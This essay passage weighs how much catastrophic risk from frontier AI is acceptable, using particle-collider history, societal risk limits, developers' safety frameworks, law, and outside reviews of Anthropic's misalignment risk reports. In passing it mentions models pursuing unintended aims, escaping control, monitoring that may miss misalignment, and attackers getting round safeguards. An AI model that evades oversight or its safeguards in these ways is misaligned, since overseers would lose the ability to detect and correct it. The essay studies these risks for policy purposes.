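Some gambles expose everyone at once and cannot be repeated if they go wrong. In the late 1990s, people asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, an American laboratory, could destroy the Earth. In one scenario, the collider would create a hypothetical particle called a killer strangelet, which would convert the matter around it until nothing was left of the planet.

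Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this could not happen. Two teams also looked for evidence in nature, where cosmic rays cause similar collisions. The Moon, for example, has survived them for 4.5 billion years. The teams used such facts to calculate the highest risk consistent with observations. One team's main limit, which it called "safe and stringent", was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

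The physicist Adrian Kent challenged that team's claims in January 2000. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limit by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a cautious society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad. The other team had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the comment after Kent criticised it.

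These figures were upper limits, not estimates, and Kent accepted that the real risk was probably tiny or zero. His question was whether the limits alone were reassuring enough. To find a better standard, he reasoned as follows:

1. British guidelines for nuclear waste did not allow a risk above 1 in a million per year of an event that would typically kill about five people.
2. Killing 6 billion people is about a billion times as bad as killing five. The limit should therefore be about a billion times lower, or 1 in 10¹⁵ per year.
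3. A society that especially wants to avoid catastrophes should demand a risk far below even that.
4. If 10 billion people were alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 1 in 10²² per year.

The second step depends on adding up deaths across everyone exposed, which a limit on each individual's risk does not do. If everyone on Earth faced the yearly risk of 1 in a million that Britain's nuclear scheme treats as broadly acceptable, about 6,000 people a year would die on average. Kent's limit is a billion times stricter than Britain's. The physicists' figure also looks reassuring to an individual, since Kent compares a risk of that size to an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. He was right that this comparison is not enough, because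 the number of people exposed surely matters.

Kent conceded that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but the physicists had not made that argument. Others compared the collider's risk with that of asteroids, which have perhaps a 1 in a billion chance per year of wiping out humanity. Kent was unconvinced, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally.

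He also objected that physicists and administrators had set the standard themselves, and he wanted people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on limits on acceptable risk beforehand. The physicists could at least estimate an upper limit on the risk, because the Moon has survived similar collisions from cosmic rays. Frontier AI models have no comparable natural record from which to estimate such a limit.

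### Future people and the risk of holding back

Kent's strictest limit takes account of people who may never be born. Many philosophers who also take account of these people conclude that preventing extinction is one of the most important things anyone can do. Pettigrew showed that a cautious attitude to risk can reverse this conclusion.

He imagines a donor who could help prevent human extinction. If humanity survives, its very long future might be happy, or it might be miserable, with, say, a small group enslaving everyone else. In his illustration, the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad, and the donation raises the probability of the happy future three times as much as that of the miserable one. Under expected utility theory, the donor should therefore give.

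But Pettigrew gives the happy future a probability of only one in a million, and a cautious risk function heavily discounts unlikely improvements. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the donation adds more than 300,000 times as much weight to the misery as to the happiness, so the donor should prefer to pay for a peaceful end to humanity.

The result depends on Pettigrew's probabilities, which he calls very speculative. If the happy future had an even chance, the same cautious donor would pay to prevent extinction. Pettigrew does not endorse the conclusion in the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), and he expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the ethical assumptions behind it. According to his earlier draft, Buchak has used the same theory to argue that preventing extinction should take priority over improving people's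 health today. The theory gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, but it does not determine whether extinction or endless misery is worse.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that a cautious donor could work directly against the causes of a miserable future, such as permanent dictatorship. Trying to bring about extinction would probably involve violence and could make such a future more likely.

They also doubt that anyone can follow the risk attitudes of future people, because present choices affect who will exist. Suppose a woman could have a cautious child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. If she waited, she would have a different child, who would love risk but would certainly have a merely satisfactory life. If she follows the attitude of whichever child she will have, either choice is wrong, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving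 child's favours having a child now. In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen likewise disputes that respect for future people's attitudes requires caution on their behalf. An AI catastrophe could still harm future people terribly, so their interests can count even if their risk attitudes cannot guide the decision.

Holding back AI can also be a gamble. In the deployment example, not deploying had a value of 0, as if nothing bad could follow from it. But if there were a 1 in 200 chance of a pandemic as bad as the AI disaster, and the AI system would prevent it, someone with the risk function *p*² would value not deploying at about −5 and deploying at about −0.15. The same cautious person who refused to deploy before should now prefer to deploy.

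The estimated chance of the pandemic needs as much evidence as that of the AI disaster. If the company waits a year for that evidence, it can still release the system later, whereas nobody can undo an extinction. But a later release would not help people who die that year of a disease the system would have helped to cure.

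## How can differing tolerances be turned into deployment thresholds?

People with different risk tolerances still need one rule for each AI release, and a company can follow that rule only if it can check whether a model meets it. Frontier developers' safety frameworks contain such rules. Most of them describe what a model can do, so outsiders have to guess from a company's safeguards how much harm it would accept.

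### What developers have written down

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. None of the twelve developers stated a risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Several described only the severity:

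| Developer | Harm described in the framework | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse | Any probability, and any limit for loss of control |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The probability it would accept |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from scams | The probability it would accept |
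| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | A definition of either "heightened" or "severe" |

Even these descriptions contain value judgements. xAI's figures pair 100 deaths with $1 billion, which works out at $10 million per death, close to the value US agencies use. OpenAI's figures work out at roughly $100 million per person killed or gravely injured. Neither company is likely to have meant these ratios as prices.

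Almost every developer scored 0% on seeking outside guidance or public input when setting its tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10% for mentioning research and information shared through industry forums. The researchers looked only at the frameworks, so a company that consulted the public without saying so there would have scored zero. Three of the researchers had also helped write the ideal they measured the companies against. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

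The capability thresholds were often vague too. Most developers used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. One of OpenAI's thresholds was more exact. It applied if AI produced a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. No developer set a numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of attempts to bypass them.

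Companies also change their frameworks. xAI's draft included specific capability thresholds, but the company left them out of the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the May 2025 policy that the researchers scored.

In the versions scored, OpenAI and Anthropic both let themselves judge their safeguards partly against those of competitors. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another company developed an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues warn about this kind of shifting baseline. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. After 25 releases, the newest model could be almost 11 times as risky as the original, even though every release followed the rule.

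Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing the language of safety engineering without the socially agreed limits that give it meaning. One example is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers normally start with a limit and use the safety case to show that the system meets it. For example, in the strictest standard class they describe, a protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 times that it is needed. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to help set the limit.

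They are right to object to the missing limit, since nobody can show that a system is acceptably safe until someone has decided how much risk is acceptable. But they write mainly about military AI and want engineers to assess each system for a specific use, which suits a targeting system better than a chatbot with millions of uses. They also dismiss extinction risk as speculative, which leaves out the harm that worries some developers most.

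### From a tolerance to a test

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, which defines what probability and severity of harm is too much. Analysts then work out how a model could lead to that harm, which abilities would push the risk over that threshold, and which safeguards would bring it back down. The abilities identified this way become the capability thresholds. Because risk estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

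Campos and colleagues turn this idea into a chain of measurements:

1. Set a risk tolerance, such as less than a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage.
2. Choose a risk indicator, which is something testers can measure that rises with the danger. A model's score on a set of hacking tasks is one example.
3. Choose a control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work.
4. Use a model of the risk to calculate how strong the safeguards must be at each level of ability.
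5. Stop development if the safeguards fall short.

For any risk tolerance, a more capable model needs stronger safeguards. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year try to use a model for a $500 million attack, and a group that gets past the safeguards has a 5% chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is roughly 20 × 5% × the share of groups that get past. To keep that risk to 1% or less, the safeguards may let through at most 1% of the groups. If the next model raises the chance of success to 20%, they may let through at most 0.25%.

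By the same calculation, if society tolerates only a 0.01% chance of such an attack each year, the first model's safeguards can let through at most one group in 10,000. People who disagree about acceptable risk therefore disagree about how much to spend on safeguards and how many harmless requests those safeguards may block.

Campos and colleagues describe risk tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants its model to write excellent code might allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to biological risks. They think regulators should set the total budget through a democratically legitimate process, and that until then developers should publish their own tolerances and consult the public. But a budget for each company does not limit the combined risk from all companies. If ten companies each use a full 1% yearly budget, the chance that at least one causes the harm in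 a given year is nearly 10%.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (an average of 1.22), but agreed less strongly with using them to set capability thresholds (0.56). On a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, participants from companies were neutral (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70).

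The sample came mostly from leading AI institutions and a network of policy experts at the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. It was not designed to represent the whole field. The survey's many questions about thresholds may also have implied that thresholds are desirable.

### One person's risk and many people's deaths

A limit can apply to individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying, or to societal risk, which is the chance of an accident that kills many people. The two can lead to very different conclusions about AI.

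Suppose an AI disaster would kill a million people at random from a world population of 8 billion. If it had a 1 in 125 chance of happening each year, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would be 1 in a million, which Britain's nuclear scheme would treat as broadly acceptable. Yet few people would be comfortable with a 1 in 125 chance each year of a million deaths.

A societal limit fixes this by making the allowed probability fall as the number of deaths rises. A common rule is:

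allowed yearly probability of *N* or more deaths = *C* ÷ *N*ᵃ

The constant *C* sets how strict the rule is overall, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it tightens for larger disasters. Once *a* is chosen, *C* can be calculated from the British limit for a single industrial site, under which a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people is intolerable. With *a* = 1, *C* is 50 ÷ 5,000, or 0.01. With *a* = 2, *C* is 50² ÷ 5,000, or 0.5. The table also includes the exponent of 1.2 that advisers to American nuclear regulators once proposed for early deaths.

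| Deaths | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 720 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | About 1 in 35 trillion | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

For an accident that kills a million people, the limit is 1 in 10⁸ with an exponent of 1 and 5 in 10¹³ with an exponent of 2. The second limit is 20,000 times stricter, although both rules set the same limit for an accident that kills 50.

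The exponent sets how much more heavily a large disaster counts than many small ones with the same total deaths. With an exponent of 1, an accident that kills a million people counts the same as 20,000 accidents that kill 50 each. With an exponent of 2, it counts the same as 400 million such accidents. No study of AI can show which exponent is right, because the exponent is part of a society's risk tolerance and someone has to choose it.

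An exponent above 1 is reasonable because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, and one that kills everyone also prevents future generations from existing. But with an exponent of 2, a government would prefer 99 accidents that kill ten people each to one that kills 100, even though this means 890 more deaths. The Netherlands has long used 2 as a guide for hazardous industrial sites, while British analysts usually extend their limit with an exponent of 1.

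The threshold also depends on the starting point. Kent's limit for the particle collider, 1 in 10¹⁵ per year, follows the same rule with an exponent of 1, but starts from a British nuclear waste guideline about 2,000 times stricter than the limit for industrial sites. An AI rule would also have to define what counts as a site. If 1,000 factories were each at the British industrial limit, an accident killing at least 50 people would happen about every five years. A limit for each AI model would let the total risk grow with every release, so a limit on the whole industry makes more sense for the largest disasters.

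### Copying limits from other industries

One option is to borrow an existing number rather than choose a new one. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries.

Aviation's limit of one in a billion flight hours for each possible catastrophic failure is a tempting model because it is clear. At that rate, an aircraft flying nonstop would have a given failure about once in 114,000 years. Regulators derived the limit from the industry's record, in which serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They decided that new designs should do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100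 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

The limit therefore applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. It is also part of a scale that becomes 100 times stricter at each step. The class below catastrophic covers failures that may kill a small number of people. These must happen less than once in ten million flight hours, according to *upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a collection of safety limits posted on the forum LessWrong.

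AI has no accident record to derive such a number from, and it is unclear what unit would replace the flight hour. If people used a model for a billion hours a month, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use would allow one catastrophe a month.

Specialists from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries discussed such comparisons at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants warned that frontier AI's risks are hard to estimate because the technology is new, changes constantly, has few past incidents and serves many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. That is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI now, but nuclear engineers could at least study how often pumps and valves failed.

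In Schuett and colleagues' survey, experts gave modest support to basing risk thresholds on other industries (0.61), expert opinion (0.63) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday activities (−0.02), the method Starr pioneered.

### Asking people what they would tolerate

A more direct approach is to ask people what probability of an AI disaster they would accept. No well-known survey seems to do this. Surveys mostly measure how likely people think a disaster is. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power was about 50%. The audience was self-selected, and their estimates do not show what chance they would have accepted.

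Schuett and colleagues' study included an online public consultation, but only 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. The consultation's six questions covered topics such as how to measure AI systems and what to require of systems that exceed a threshold. None was about how much risk people would accept.

Asking people directly for a probability might not work well. Few have a considered view on whether 1 in a million is much better than 1 in 100,000. When researchers repeated the 1978 survey of hazards, people gave strange answers even about familiar risks such as skiing and smoking.

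People may find it easier to choose between accidents. Researchers could ask how many accidents that kill 100 people each would be as bad as one that kills 1,000. An answer of ten implies an exponent of 1, about 16 implies 1.2, and 100 implies 2. This would measure people's aversion to large disasters without asking them to judge tiny probabilities. But the answers might not hold for a disaster that kills a billion people, and participants would need time to see what each answer implies.

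Researchers would then have to combine the answers, and the result depends heavily on the method. In the earlier example, A tolerated a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and C tolerated 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, which is close to A's limit and 500 times looser than C's. The geometric mean, which treats each tenfold difference as an equal step, is about 1 in 32,000. Neither method is neutral, and anyone who thinks cautious people should get extra weight, as Pettigrew does when a gamble endangers others, could choose a threshold still closer to C's limit.

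### Different limits for different risks

People don't have to agree on a single number if they can set a separate limit for each harm. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study strongly supported separate limits (1.22) and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). Campos and colleagues suggest measuring cyberattacks in economic damage and biological risks in deaths. This reduces the need to put a price on a life, but someone still has to track the total risk, because ten separate limits of 1 in 1,000 a year would together allow a yearly risk of about 1%.

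A narrow set of limits can also leave out harms that develop slowly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, cover large-scale discrimination and misinformation as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend strict capability thresholds where tests can show that a model would help someone make a weapon. For misinformation, they suggest that a substantial increase in risk might lead to stronger safeguards or restrictions on particular uses instead of a halt to development.

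Limits could also be stricter for people who have not chosen the risk. American rules for space launches allow a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per launch for staff at neighbouring sites, but only 1 in a million for other members of the public. Britain's nuclear scheme uses the same factor of ten between workers and the public. An AI developer could similarly set one limit for adults who choose to use a medical chatbot and a stricter one for patients whose hospital uses it without asking them. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, almost everyone at risk is a bystander, so the stricter limit would apply in nearly every case.

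### Using thresholds when the estimates are poor

Current estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to show whether the industry meets limits this strict. In the survey of 272 specialists described earlier, participants gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks about a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. That is about 2.5% a year, or 2.5 million times the limit of 1 in 100 million for an accident that kills a million people. The comparison is very rough, because the survey's definition of a catastrophe also included large financial losses. Other specialists think the danger is close to zero, which would put the industry well within the limit.

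A clean record would help even less here than it helped person B. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million years without a disaster. Analysts can instead break a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, but the errors multiply. Suppose a scenario has five steps and each estimate could be three times too high or too low. If all five are too high, or all five too low, by that much, the result is wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the result could still easily be wrong by a factor of 12.

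Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that reliable methods for estimating AI risks are lacking (1.23). They were even more worried that companies would play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). One participant in the public consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

Even a poor estimate can be enough for some decisions. If the evidence suggests that a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the whole range is above C's limit of 1 in 1,000,000, so C can reject the model without waiting for better evidence. A's limit of 1 in 1,000 falls inside the range, so A needs to know more. This suggests that exceeding a risk threshold should prompt investigation rather than automatically block deployment. The experts strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further before deployment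 if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but they were neutral about a rule that would always forbid its release (0.00).

A published limit would also make it easier to see when a company lowers its standards. At present, a developer can decide after testing a model that the remaining risk is "acceptable", and nobody can compare that decision with an earlier promise. Koessler and colleagues add that a limit can help a company divide its safety work sensibly. A company might find that cyberattacks account for most of the risk its limit allows, while it spends most of its safety money on preventing something else.

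Raman and colleagues want "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. They suggest developers could set some capability thresholds halfway to human expert level, especially for models that anyone can download, because developers cannot withdraw those later. They would also set some thresholds without assuming that safeguards reduce the risk, since attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

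Raman and colleagues describe two ways to treat uncertain test results. Suppose a model may raise a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task by no more than 10 percentage points. A trial finds an increase of 6 points, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 11. The model passes if the developer compares the limit with the average result, but not if the developer uses the top of the range. In the second case, they would have the developer run a larger trial. That takes time and money and delays any benefits from the model, so even the choice of a statistical test depends partly on risk tolerance.

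## Who should apply the thresholds, and how can the public take part?

Estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that two honest people can study the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets a risk limit. Who decides can therefore matter as much as the limit. At present the developer usually decides, even where a law applies.

### What the law leaves to developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are dangers large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act does not specify how much of this risk is acceptable. Under a code of practice published in July 2025, developers who sign must write their own criteria for accepting a risk, define levels of risk in terms of what their models can do, leave a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if it meets the criteria.

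Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test their models, fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model. It could therefore reject a developer's risk criteria as too lax, though the law sets no number to compare them with.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a severity but no probability. The company chooses its own capability thresholds and decides which safeguards are good enough. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but a company can comply by writing a weak framework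 and following it. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

### Four possible judges

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
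|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model best and can act at once | Profits from a release |
| Regulator | Can demand evidence and stop a release | Has few specialists and may face political pressure |
| Court | Hears both sides and can force disclosure | Usually acts only after someone has been harmed |
| Independent evaluator | Has technical skill and no product to sell | Depends on the developer for access and cannot stop a release |

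Developers can fail to apply even the safeguards they have promised. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on chats with its contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but outsiders learned of it only after it had lasted eleven months.

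A regulator can act against a developer's wishes, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5. But without a published standard, outsiders could not tell whether officials had applied a consistent limit.

Courts have a standard of their own. In American negligence law, judges often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of loss

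Suppose a $2 million safeguard would have removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so a company that skipped the safeguard was careless. Courts using this test compare costs with benefits, much as a regulator might, but they normally do so after an accident. They also have to estimate the probability of the loss, which is the hardest thing to establish for AI.

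Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability cannot ensure safety by itself because it doesn't give companies the right incentives. One reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a disaster could cost ten times a company's value, the company could lose only a tenth of that amount in a lawsuit.

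### An outsider reviews a "low risk" verdict

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, including the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covered misalignment, which means that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. It also graded many of the steps in its argument in words. For example, it thought its models were "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

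In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the report's internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

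The reason for a "low" rating determines how long the rating will last. If good safeguards keep the risk low, the next model may be safe too, but if the models are too weak to do much damage, the rating could become wrong as soon as a stronger one arrives. A regulator who asked only whether the risk was below the limit would have heard "yes" from both Anthropic and METR, and would have missed that they disagreed about the reason.

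Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Even with a written capability threshold, then, the developer and the evaluator could still disagree about whether a model had reached it.

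The public cannot easily judge who was right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a legitimate reason, but readers must now trust METR because they can't check its work.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that evaluators such as METR shouldn't apply the thresholds. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work from the same research centre. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time. METR's blunt criticism in October is some evidence that these ties don't silence it. The objection about authority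 is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't delay a release.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Some proposed remedies come from developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require frontier companies to conduct risk assessments, undergo outside testing and audits, and host evaluators with employee-like access. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

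Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. This delay may have disadvantaged the company, unlike a call for a slowdown that the president opposes. But outsiders cannot know when training would otherwise have begun.

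The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked for strict limits. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out rivals. The worry is reasonable because complying with rules burdens small companies more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million spends 20%.

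But several parts of the plan are odd choices for a company seeking protection. Amodei opposes a single national law that overrides stricter state laws, and he opposes immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. Industries that want weak regulation usually ask for both. The waiting period would not obviously help the leader either. If one company finishes a model six weeks before its rival and both must wait 60 days, the gap is still six weeks. A law could also exempt small developers, as SB 53 does by applying its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

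Capture seems more likely when officials carry out such a law than when Congress writes it. The government would need specialists to design the tests, and most people with the right experience have worked for the companies or hope to. It would help to require evaluators to disclose their ties and publish their reasoning, and to pay them from public funds.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that this would probably require an international agreement because American companies are not that far ahead of Chinese ones. On this view, applying the thresholds well in Washington is not enough if developers elsewhere could build the same dangerous system.

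### When people trust a judge of risk

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a local nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as officials lying to the government, reduced trust far more than good news increased it. One explanation is that an accident is visible, while years of safe operation produce no news.

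The only item that raised trust substantially described a board of local citizens and environmentalists that monitored the plant and had the legal authority to shut it down. Students were only imagining their reactions, but the result suggests that the power to stop an activity reassures people more than promises of careful management.

Later studies qualified the claim that trust is fragile. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had a bigger effect than good news. But this was partly because most people already disliked GM food. People with clear views interpreted events to fit those views, so bad news affected supporters less than opponents. Bad news outweighed good news most clearly among people with no strong view. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found that the difference also depended on how specific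 the news was and how dangerous people considered the industry.

People apparently rely on trust when they cannot judge a hazard for themselves. In 2000 Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that when people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities managing it saw less risk and more benefit in it. Trust made no significant difference for hazards people knew well.

These are correlations, and the cause can run the other way. In another study of GM food, Poortinga and Pidgeon found that people's trust in regulators seemed to reflect what they already thought of the food. Someone who dislikes AI may distrust its makers for that reason.

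Even so, the findings are a problem for developers who judge their own products. Hardly anyone can judge for themselves whether a frontier model could escape control or help make a weapon, so people's views of these risks should depend heavily on trust. Yet most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A developer's assurance that a risk is "low" will probably persuade mainly those who already trust it. More assurances would change little, but giving an outsider the power to block a deployment might change more. Distrust is also useful if a developer has not earned trust, so the aim should be to make judgements of risk reliable rather than to improve the developer's reputation.

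### Combining analysis with deliberation

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that scientists assess a risk and that officials then decide, as a separate task, what to do about it. In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council concluded that this separation was not enough, because value judgements enter before the assessment begins. If a study of a chemical plant counts only deaths from cancer, it can't help residents who are mainly worried about asthma or the price of their homes.

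The council recommended an "analytic-deliberative" process, in which experts and the people affected work together from the start. Applied to an AI release, it might go like this:

1. Officials, developers, specialists and members of the public agree on the decision to be made and the harms that matter.
2. They choose the options to compare, such as a full release, a release to selected users or a delay.
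3. Specialists estimate the effects of each option and state how uncertain they are.
4. The group discusses the results, asks for more analysis where it needs it, and returns to earlier steps if something important is missing.
5. Officials decide, and explain how they used what they heard.

In this process, the public helps specialists decide which scientific facts are worth finding, but does not vote on the facts themselves. A later review by the council, in 2008, found that public participation usually improved environmental decisions and made people more likely to accept them. These benefits depended on organisers running the process well, and a badly run process could make matters worse.

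### Assemblies and polls on AI

In a citizens' assembly or jury, a small group studies a question and makes recommendations. Its members are often picked by lottery to resemble the population. A deliberative poll uses a larger random sample. Participants answer a survey, read balanced material, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree, and answer the survey again. Researchers can then estimate what the public would think if it had time to learn about the subject.

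| Process | Participants | Views | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizens' juries, 2019 | Two juries of 18, chosen to resemble the population | Preferred accuracy to explanations in health care, but not in recruitment or criminal justice | Informed official guidance on explaining AI decisions |
| Meta and Stanford forum, 2023 | 1,545 people from samples in four countries | Became more positive about AI | Meta did not have to act on the results |
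| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, who voted on rules for a chatbot | No survey before and after | Anthropic added one principle to its rules for Claude 3 |

The British juries come closest to measuring tolerance. They had to choose between an accurate AI system that nobody could explain and a less accurate one that provided explanations. Jurors mostly wanted accuracy for diagnosing a stroke, but they put at least as much weight on an explanation for deciding who should get a job interview. Their choices suggest that people's tolerance for an opaque system depends on what they stand to gain from it.

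In the Meta forum, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States broadly accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a machine. In Anthropic's exercise, people wrote and voted on statements online without discussing them, so it was closer to a survey than an assembly. The principle Anthropic adopted from it encouraged respect for disability rights.

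Belgium held a more conventional assembly in early 2024, when 60 residents chosen by lottery spent three weekends discussing AI and gave their conclusions to the government. It is hard to trace any decision to their work. By contrast, Ireland's assembly on abortion recommended a change to the constitution, and the government put the question to a referendum in 2018, where 66% of voters approved it. The assembly had influence partly because politicians had agreed in advance to respond.

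None of these processes on AI asked what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. The two that companies organised asked how chatbots should behave, which assumes that the company will release them.

### An evening at Harvard

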